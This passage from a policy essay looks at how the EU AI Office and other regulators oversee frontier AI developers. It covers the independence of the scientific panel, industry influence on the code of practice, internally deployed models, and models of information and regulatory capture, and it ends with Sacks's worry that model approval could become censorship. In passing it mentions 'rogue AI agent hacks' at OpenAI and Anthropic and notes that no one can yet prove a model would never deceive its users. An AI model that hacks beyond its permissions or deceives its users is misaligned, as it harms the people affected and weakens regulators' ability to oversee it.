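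The Act also gives the Office a scientific panel of independent experts, and the Commission appointed 60 of them in June 2026. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if a majority of its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Office can then use its powers to investigate. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

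The panel's access to that information is narrow. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Office can refuse the panel's request if it foresees a risk to confidentiality. If the Office agrees, only the members assigned to the task can read the developer's answer, typically one lead and two who assist. An alert needs 31 votes in a panel of 60, so most members may have to vote on evidence that only three have read in full. The panel publishes its opinions, except where they would disclose business secrets or the EU's "strategic interests", a term that could be interpreted broadly.

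An October 2024 draft of the rules for the independent scientific panel required experts to have no conflicts of interest. The final version narrowed this to independence from AI providers, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reports. Members cannot work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, including relevant interests of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warned that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics, so the Commission would find it impossible to manage conflicts of interest. It added that developers could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial.

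A stricter rule might have excluded many of the people who know most about frontier models. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, wanted members who had tested such models from outside the companies. He also objected to the national quotas that EU governments had insisted on, because he doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a suitable expert.

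The European Commission's list of panel members includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors. OpenAI's agreement is with Apollo, not with him personally, so whether the ban covers it depends on how the Commission interprets "contractual relationship". The list also includes Alessandro Abate, whom the Office appointed as its lead scientific adviser. The rules allow this because they require independence from AI companies but not from the Office. However, the panel would be a better check on the Office if none of its members worked for it.

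### Who shaped the code of practice

The Act's duties are broad, so a code of practice sets out in detail how developers of general-purpose models can meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from autumn 2024, with contributions from about a thousand participants, including companies, academics, rights holders and civil-society groups. The experts published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025.

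Model developers took part in the general meetings and also had separate workshops with the experts in charge. In April 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that this gave the companies privileged access and had helped them weaken the code. Civil-society groups also criticised the third draft, which no longer required developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination and instead listed it among the risks they could consider.

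The Commission justified the workshops on the grounds that the developers were the code's main addressees. Article 56 of the Act gives this some support, since it lets the Office invite model developers to help draw up a code, while civil society and academics may support the process. The unequal access could still be harmful, even with a legal basis.

The workshops gave the companies an opportunity to steer the code, and the third draft moved in a direction that suited them. Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence of what caused the change, which is missing. The experts may have changed the list because companies asked them to, or because they thought developers could assess hacking and weapons risks more reliably than discrimination. Full notes of the workshops would help settle which.

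Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Christoph reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while other developers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. This difference gives companies another reason to care about what the code contains.

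### Models that the Office may not know about

Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that legal powers like the Office's are weakest for models that companies use only internally. Employees may use such a model to write code or speed up research, often with fewer safeguards than the company would put on a public product. Outside users, journalists and researchers may notice problems with a public model, but they have no access to an internal one, so regulators know only what the company chooses to reveal.

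Kwon and Casper write that "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel." A regulator can't ask about a model if it doesn't know that the model exists. To establish that the law applies, it may also need to know how powerful the model is and how the company uses it, but it can't demand those facts until the law applies.

The summer's events partly support them. The Commission learned of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents because the companies told it before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, members of the scientific panel said they were concerned that many other incidents may go unreported.

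But the argument is overstated for the companies that matter most. The Office knows about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all sell models in Europe. Article 91 refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which suggests that the Commission must have a particular model in mind. Even if it didn't know of any internal models, the Commission could still name a model that is on sale and ask which internal models helped to build or test it, since the answer may bear on whether the public model is safe.

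The Act may also cover many internal models directly. Kwon and Casper point out that it applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". If the company builds its own model into such a system, a recital in the Act treats the model as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper consider the exemption for scientific research narrow, and doubt that it covers a system that speeds up commercial AI development. No court has tested this reading. It applies most clearly to use within the EU, so the Act may not cover a model that only researchers in San Francisco use.

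Providers must already report some models without being asked. Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or once the provider knows that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets this threshold if its training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Office could therefore hear of a large model before its training ends. But a developer might argue that it is not the "provider" of a model it never intends to sell, because the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market.

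The Office has several ways to learn about an internal model, and each has a gap:

| Source of information | What the Office could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a large model | That the model exists | A developer may argue that a model it never sells is exempt |
| Safety framework under the code | The company's general approach to risk | It contains no detailed results for individual models |
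| Report of a serious incident | What went wrong | It reveals little about normal use |
| Whistleblower | Anything an insider knows | The insider has to recognise a problem and take a risk |
| Formal request | Whatever the Office asks for | The Office has to know what to ask |

The code requires a detailed report on a model's abilities and risks only when the developer puts the model on the market. After that, the developer largely decides which changes are important enough for an updated report. A company that trains a model a little further every day could treat each change as minor even if their total effect was large. The FAA missed the growth of MCAS in a similar way.

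Insiders could fill some of these gaps. Employees and contractors can use the Office's online tool to report violations and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A single tip about an unknown model would let the Office send a precise request.

A more dependable remedy is a duty to register. Kwon and Casper describe several possible reforms without choosing among them, but they present the registration rule in New York's RAISE Act as a partial solution. The Act requires large developers to file a statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. The statement identifies the companies, but not the models they run internally or what those models can do. Copying this rule would add little in Europe, where the Office already knows the main companies.

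A register of models, including internal ones, would be more useful. Lawmakers would have to decide when an experiment becomes a model that a company must list. They could require registration once employees begin to rely on a model for important work, but the regulator would then depend on the company's account of how employees use it. A threshold based on the computing power used to run the model would be easier to verify, though it might miss a small but dangerous model. The register would also need strong protection, since thieves and foreign governments could use it to identify models worth stealing.

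### Too few people to read the answers

The Office needs specialists who can interpret what companies send and notice what they leave out. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that, according to Virkkunen, the Office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

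Before the expansion, the safety unit was about as large as the FAA office that supervised Boeing's representatives, but it has about ten companies to question instead of one. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

Outside experts can help with testing, but the Office faces the same shortage of qualified, independent people as the planned American verifiers. Virkkunen told reporters that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work takes talent and time. More documents won't help much if the Office lacks both. A company could answer every request in full and still send more than the safety unit can read.

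## Whether control of information amounts to political power

If an oversight office can demand any document but can't make sense of what it receives, power shifts from the office to the company that wrote the documents, whatever the statute suggests. Almost everyone agrees that knowledge brings influence. They disagree about whether people who control information can regularly get the decision they want from someone with the legal right to decide otherwise, which would amount to political power.

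### The expert and the dilettante

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic argument that officials have this kind of influence. He wrote in *Bureaucracy* that a political master dealing with trained officials is always a "dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is a king, a parliament, an elected president or a whole people voting in referendums. Officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge secret. Weber accepted that diplomacy and the armed forces need some secrecy, but he thought officials defended it far beyond that need because a poorly informed parliament is powerless.

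Even absolute monarchs struggled to control their officials. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought a constitutional king could often control his officials better because he also heard public criticism of them, whereas an absolute monarch depended on his officials for everything he knew.

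According to Weber, only businesses know more than the bureaucracy, and only in their own field. An official who gets a statistic wrong loses no money, but a firm that miscalculates may go bankrupt, so the firm has a stronger reason to get the facts right. Secrets are also safer in a company's books than in government files. On this view, a legislator who wants to control AI is at a double disadvantage, because the regulator's staff know more than the legislator and the developer knows more than the staff.

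### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turned Weber's observation into an economic model. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is actual control over the decision. In the model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent investigates the options and recommends one. The principal can investigate too. She finds out which project suits her best with probability E, and the agent finds out which suits him best with probability e. There are three possible outcomes:

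- If the principal is informed, she chooses her own favourite and ignores the agent.
- If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite. She accepts it, because a blind choice of her own could be much worse.
- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose a regulator can work out for itself what to require of a developer 20 percent of the time (E = 0.2), and the developer knows what it wants 90 percent of the time (e = 0.9). The regulator has the legal right to decide every time, but the developer's choice prevails with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The regulator makes its own choice in 20 percent of cases, and nothing happens in the other 8 percent.

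The 72 percent figure measures who decides, not how many decisions are bad. If the two sides prefer the same option half the time, the regulator gets what it would have wanted in 56 percent of cases (20 plus half of 72). Without the developer's advice, it would do so in only 20 percent. The regulator is therefore sensible to defer to the developer, even though the developer gets its way against the regulator's wishes in another 36 percent of cases.

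If the regulator learned more, raising E to 0.6, and the developer stayed equally well informed, the developer's share of decisions would fall to 36 percent. But Aghion and Tirole show that agents investigate less when they expect the principal to overrule them. They contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing and more checking improves behaviour. AI oversight involves both situations. Closer checks should discourage a developer from hiding a bad test result, but they might also discourage it from looking for new safety methods that a regulator could reject.

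In the model, a company may also have reason not to educate its regulator. If the regulator is informed, the company gets a fraction β of the benefit of its own favourite option. If the regulator is uninformed, the company gets the full benefit with probability e. It therefore gains from helping the regulator learn only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.9, the regulator's preferred decision would have to be worth more than 90 percent as much to the company as its own. An agent who has the final say has no such reason to withhold information, since nobody can use it to overrule him. Developers may therefore volunteer less information to a regulator that gains the power to block AI models than to an adviser.

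### Winning approval with an honest test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how someone can steer a rational decision maker without concealing or falsifying anything. In its example, a prosecutor chooses what investigation to conduct and must report the full result to a judge. The example also applies to a developer that designs the safety test for its own models.

Suppose 30 out of every 100 models are safe, and nobody yet knows which. An official will approve a model only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be safe, so without a test she rejects them all. The developer wants every model approved. It chooses the test and reports the result truthfully, and the official knows exactly how the test works.

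The developer's best test passes all 30 safe models, because failing any of them would only cost it approvals. The test also passes as many unsafe models as the official will tolerate. If x is the share of unsafe models that pass, the probability that a model with a pass is safe is:

30 / (30 + 70x)

This has to be at least 0.5, so 70x can't be more than 30, and x can't be more than 3/7. The test therefore passes 30 of the 70 unsafe models along with the 30 safe ones.

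| For every 100 models | Approved | Approved and safe | Approved and unsafe | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The developer's test | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| A test that is always right | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The developer wins approval for 60 of every 100 models, and half of those approved are unsafe. The official correctly approves 30 safe models and correctly rejects 40 unsafe ones, so she makes 70 correct decisions, as many as if she had rejected everything. She gains nothing from the test, even though nobody has lied to her and she knows why the developer chose it.

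In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara apply similar reasoning to a drug company choosing its early experiments. AI laboratories that helped write the tests for a standards body like the one Hassabis proposed would have the same opportunity.

The result depends partly on the decision being yes or no. A model that is barely 50 percent likely to be safe gets the same approval as one that is certainly safe, so the developer has no reason to prove more. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician who can choose any point on a scale. The lobbyist then does best with either a fully revealing study or no study at all, depending on how far the two sides' aims differ. Industries do seem to produce slanted studies, perhaps because, as Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest, the audience is not fully rational, lobbyists can distort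 results afterwards, or the real incentives differ from those in the example.

### Changing what officials want

Both models take the regulator's goals as fixed. The sociologist Wendy Li, who once worked in the office of the US Trade Representative, argues in *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (2023) that lobbyists can also change those goals. Her research included 33 interviews, emails obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, and six months of fieldwork in Washington (Dayen 2023). Li compares politics to a sport in which one kind of power is winning the game, a second is being the referee, and a third is deciding what the field and the rules are and whether there is a game at all.

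Her case is the "digital trade" policy that the United States developed from the early 2010s. Film studios and record labels had already persuaded trade officials that internet platforms should be responsible for pirated material. Technology companies instead wanted trade agreements to protect the flow of data across borders and limit the platforms' liability. They joined associations that negotiators already knew, and some of their lobbyists were former officials. They met negotiators over coffee as well as in formal meetings, and explained businesses that the officials didn't understand.

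The lobbyists presented data as a traded good or service like any other, so a restriction on it looked like a tariff. This moved the subject from the officials who handled intellectual property to those who handled services. The US International Trade Commission, whose research the negotiators relied on, then expanded its work on digital trade, using data largely from the companies. It raised its estimate of how much digital trade would add to economic growth. Industry groups repeated this finding to the negotiators, who were thus receiving the companies' own information as independent research.

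Li argues that the officials had come to regard the industry's agenda as the national interest and were not giving in to anyone. Li's *Technology, Regulation, and Capture*, a summary of her research, describes this kind of capture as "a veneer of consensus" that suppresses alternatives.

This is a problem for Carpenter and Moss's test, which starts from a stated public interest. If the industry has helped to define that interest, policy can serve the industry without appearing to depart from the public interest. But capture as Li describes it is also hard to distinguish from honest persuasion. Free movement of data may benefit the country, and an official who learns this from a lobbyist hasn't necessarily been captured. When Dayen's magazine asked Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, about a similar set of trade rules, he said they reflected the administration's basic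 values, an answer that a captured official and a sincerely persuaded one would both give.

*Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review, tries to make cultural capture easier to test with 33 behavioural indicators. Its definition includes marginalising alternative viewpoints, which researchers can at least look for in diaries and meeting records. Officials who have heard the best opposing arguments and still agree with the industry are much less likely to be captured than those who have met only lobbyists.

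### Taking authority back

Later events in Li's case count against the idea that information amounts to power. In 2023 Katherine Tai, Biden's trade representative, told the World Trade Organization that the United States no longer supported the digital trade proposal it had once led. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Research from Wendy Li Featured in New York Times Op-Ed* (2023) quotes the newspaper's comment that Tai was taking the pen away from Meta, Google and Amazon. The companies had spent about a decade building the consensus, and Li had told Dayen only months earlier that eroding it would be an uphill battle, but an official with formal authority could still abandon it.

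Weber warned against assuming that indispensable people are powerful. Slaves did not rule the economies that depended on their labour. He also observed that a bureaucracy will work for almost anyone who controls the top of it, so an occupying enemy needs to replace only the most senior officials. Kings replaced uncooperative officials with ambitious juniors and set experts against one another in councils, so that no adviser could control what the king knew.

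Aghion and Tirole allow for something similar in a variant they call contingent delegation, in which the agent can start a project without permission but the principal can stop it later at some cost. She tolerates small losses and intervenes when a project is bad enough to justify the cost. They compare this to a legislature that leaves many decisions to a president but can impeach one. An expert who makes most of the decisions under such an arrangement may be making only the ones his superior cares least about.

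To intervene, the superior has to learn that something is wrong. According to Wikisum's summary, *McCubbins and Schwartz*, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in a 1984 article that Congress prefers to let third parties watch the executive under rules that Congress has set up. They called this "fire alarm" oversight, in contrast to "police patrols", where legislators look for problems themselves. A legislator who knows nothing about pesticides can wait for farmers or doctors to complain. Much of what looks like neglect may therefore be a way for legislators to find out what matters with little effort.

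Complaints work better if outsiders can see what an agency is doing. McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast later argued, in an article quoted in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, that procedures forcing agencies to collect and disclose information make the threat of punishment more effective. These procedures also shift some of the burden of enforcement from politicians to the courts and the people affected. The threat seems real, since the legal scholar Brian Feinstein finds in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do.

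Politicians can also plan for an agency's information advantage before they create the agency. *The Political Control of Bureaucracies under Asymmetric Information* (Banks and Weingast, 1992) models politicians who design an agency expecting it to exploit what it knows. The model implies that an agency is less likely to exaggerate or understate a problem when interest groups can easily check it. *A Test of the Political Control of Bureaucracies Under Asymmetric Information* (Whitford, 2008) examined how state environmental agencies described the importance of hazardous waste problems and found evidence for this prediction.

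The drawback of this answer to Weber is that politicians escape their dependence on officials partly by depending on the groups that watch those officials. Banks and Weingast conclude that a major result of such designs is service to organised interest groups, because these groups gain influence by supplying information about the agency. In AI, the best-informed groups are usually the developers, so a design that relies on complaints could increase their influence.

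### Second opinions and the power to refuse

Rival sources of information can help. In the approval example, suppose the official runs her own check on every model that passes the developer's test, and the check catches a fifth of the unsafe ones. It stops 6 of the 30 unsafe models that pass, so her correct decisions rise from 70 to 76. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little extra information at this stage would benefit the decision maker.

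The gain can disappear if the developer expects the check. It could loosen its own test to pass an average of 37.5 unsafe models instead of 30. The official's check would catch 7.5 of them, leaving 30, and she would again make 70 correct decisions. A weak check therefore helps most when the developer doesn't expect it. A check that caught more than four-sevenths of the unsafe models would help even if the developer knew about it, because the developer could not loosen its test enough to compensate.

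Adding sources of information is also different from adding people with a veto. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains real authority when several superiors have to agree to overrule him. Three agencies that each test an AI model may learn more than one agency would, but if all three must agree to stop it, the developer needs to persuade only one of them not to.

The official's strongest tool may be a credible threat to refuse approval. Suppose she announces that she will approve only models that are at least 90 percent likely to be safe, although she would privately accept 50 percent. The developer's best choice is then a much stricter test. The same equation gives about 33 approvals, of which about 3 are unsafe, and roughly 97 correct decisions. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that, in the extreme case, a decision maker who can commit to refusing whenever any doubt remains will force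 the other side to reveal everything.

Aghion and Tirole mention a related possibility, in which the agent can prove which options would harm the principal. She can then refuse every proposal until he has ruled out the harmful ones, even if she doesn't understand the subject well enough to choose for herself.

Keeping to the refusal is hard. If a model is 80 percent likely to be safe, customers are waiting and a rival country is catching up, an official who would privately accept 50 percent will want to approve it. A standard written into law would help her resist. She also needs to ask for evidence that someone can produce. Nobody can yet show reliably that a model would never deceive its users, so an official who insisted on proof would have to reject safe models along with dangerous ones.

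### When each side is right

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, observe that scholars who equate delegation with abdication tend to assume that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, while those who disagree tend to assume that oversight is good enough to prevent this. Both assumptions are sometimes true, so whether delegation amounts to abdication depends on the circumstances.

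Control of information comes close to political power when a decision maker relies on a single source whose interests differ from hers and can't check the information before her decision takes effect. The oversight of an AI model that a company uses only internally fits this description well. Oversight that relies on outsiders to report problems also fails when the first visible sign of a problem is the disaster itself, as it might be with a model that helped someone make a biological weapon. And the power to dismiss an expert gives his superiors little control over him if he holds damaging secrets about them, as many people believed J. Edgar Hoover did.

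Formal authority matters more when the harm is visible, other sources of information exist and the decision can be reversed. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice will upset patients and doctors, and its developer can correct it. An official can also block a model while knowing much less about it than its developer, as the Commerce Department did with its directive to Anthropic in June 2026. An uninformed regulator with a veto is powerful, but it cannot tell which models deserve approval, so it may use its power badly and may come to rely on whichever company or official offers to explain the technology.

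### Would approving models lead to censorship?

An agency strong enough to overrule AI companies could itself become a danger. The political theorist Bagg (2021) argues that designers of public institutions should guard against capture from public as well as private sources. David Sacks raises a version of this worry about what AI systems would be allowed to tell people.

On an episode of All-In released on 7 November 2026, four days after the Democrats won Congress, Sacks predicted that Congress would create a federal department of AI and require its approval for every frontier model (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026). The regulators would give developers "notes" and hold back a model until the developer had addressed them. The notes would soon cover misinformation and dissent, as he said the government's pressure on social media companies had during the COVID pandemic. Sacks put the chance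 of a major Democratic push for AI legislation at 100 percent, but he did not think it would go as far as a co-host had suggested, with only the government able to use AI tools.

An official who can delay a valuable product could plausibly influence speech without any legal power over it. A developer losing money every week might agree to a change that the official could not lawfully order, and both would have reasons to keep quiet about it. There is some precedent for such pressure. In September 2025 Google's parent company told the House Judiciary Committee that the Biden administration's pressure over content had been "unacceptable and wrong".

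But those officials had no power to approve or reject Google's products. The episode is evidence that governments will pressure companies about speech, and that they can do so without an approval agency. The danger would remain without such an agency, although creating one would give officials more leverage.

The proposals Freedom Bunker describes don't mention misinformation. One bipartisan bill under negotiation would let the government block models it considers unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Another would let the Homeland Security secretary suspend or shut down AI products. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator, campaigned for an agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause. The reach of such powers would depend largely on how a law defined "unsafe".

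The obvious reply to Sacks is that a law can limit the review to catastrophic risks, and he made this point himself in July. StationLM's *Can the AI Industry Regulate Itself?* (2026), a transcript of an earlier All-In episode, records five conditions he set for supporting Hassabis's standards body:

1. It should represent the whole industry, including start-ups and open-source developers.
2. It should review only models that advance the state of the art.
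3. It should deal only with catastrophic risks, which for now meant cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It should not become "a speech regulator".
4. It should start as a voluntary scheme and prove that it works.
5. It should replace a new government agency, not add to one.

If an official told a company to change how its model discussed elections, a limit like the third would let the company challenge the order in court by citing the list. Even this narrow review would restrict some speech, since keeping a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent withholds information. But few people object to that restriction, and an outsider can usually tell a question about nerve agents from one about politics.

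Sacks counters that limits erode. In the same conversation, he worried that Anthropic would accept a limited body as a "stepping stone" to an agency with much wider powers. He was talking about the amount of regulation, not about speech, but a list of risks can grow in the same way. Minutes before he set out his conditions, his co-host David Friedberg had praised the plan and named "social manipulation" among the risks the body could test for. That concern is reasonable, because a very persuasive AI model could be dangerous. But testers would have to decide which kinds of persuasion are acceptable, which is close to what Sacks fears. Friedberg wasn't trying to introduce censorship, which suggests that a list of risks can expand to cover speech without anyone intending it.

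Officials can also apply a limit more broadly without changing its wording. The Commerce Department did this in June with its rule on military intelligence, though the concern then was hacking, not opinions.

Sacks is likely to be right if a law leaves "unsafe" undefined and lets officials delay a model through private conversations. Either party could then misuse that power, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably fire the head of such an agency at will. His critics are likely to be right if the law contains a closed list of risks, requires written reasons and lets a court rule before the delay causes harm. Officials have no good reason to hide a request to change what a chatbot says about vaccines, so the law could also require them to publish every request they make about a model's answers, except those that concern weapons or cyberattacks.
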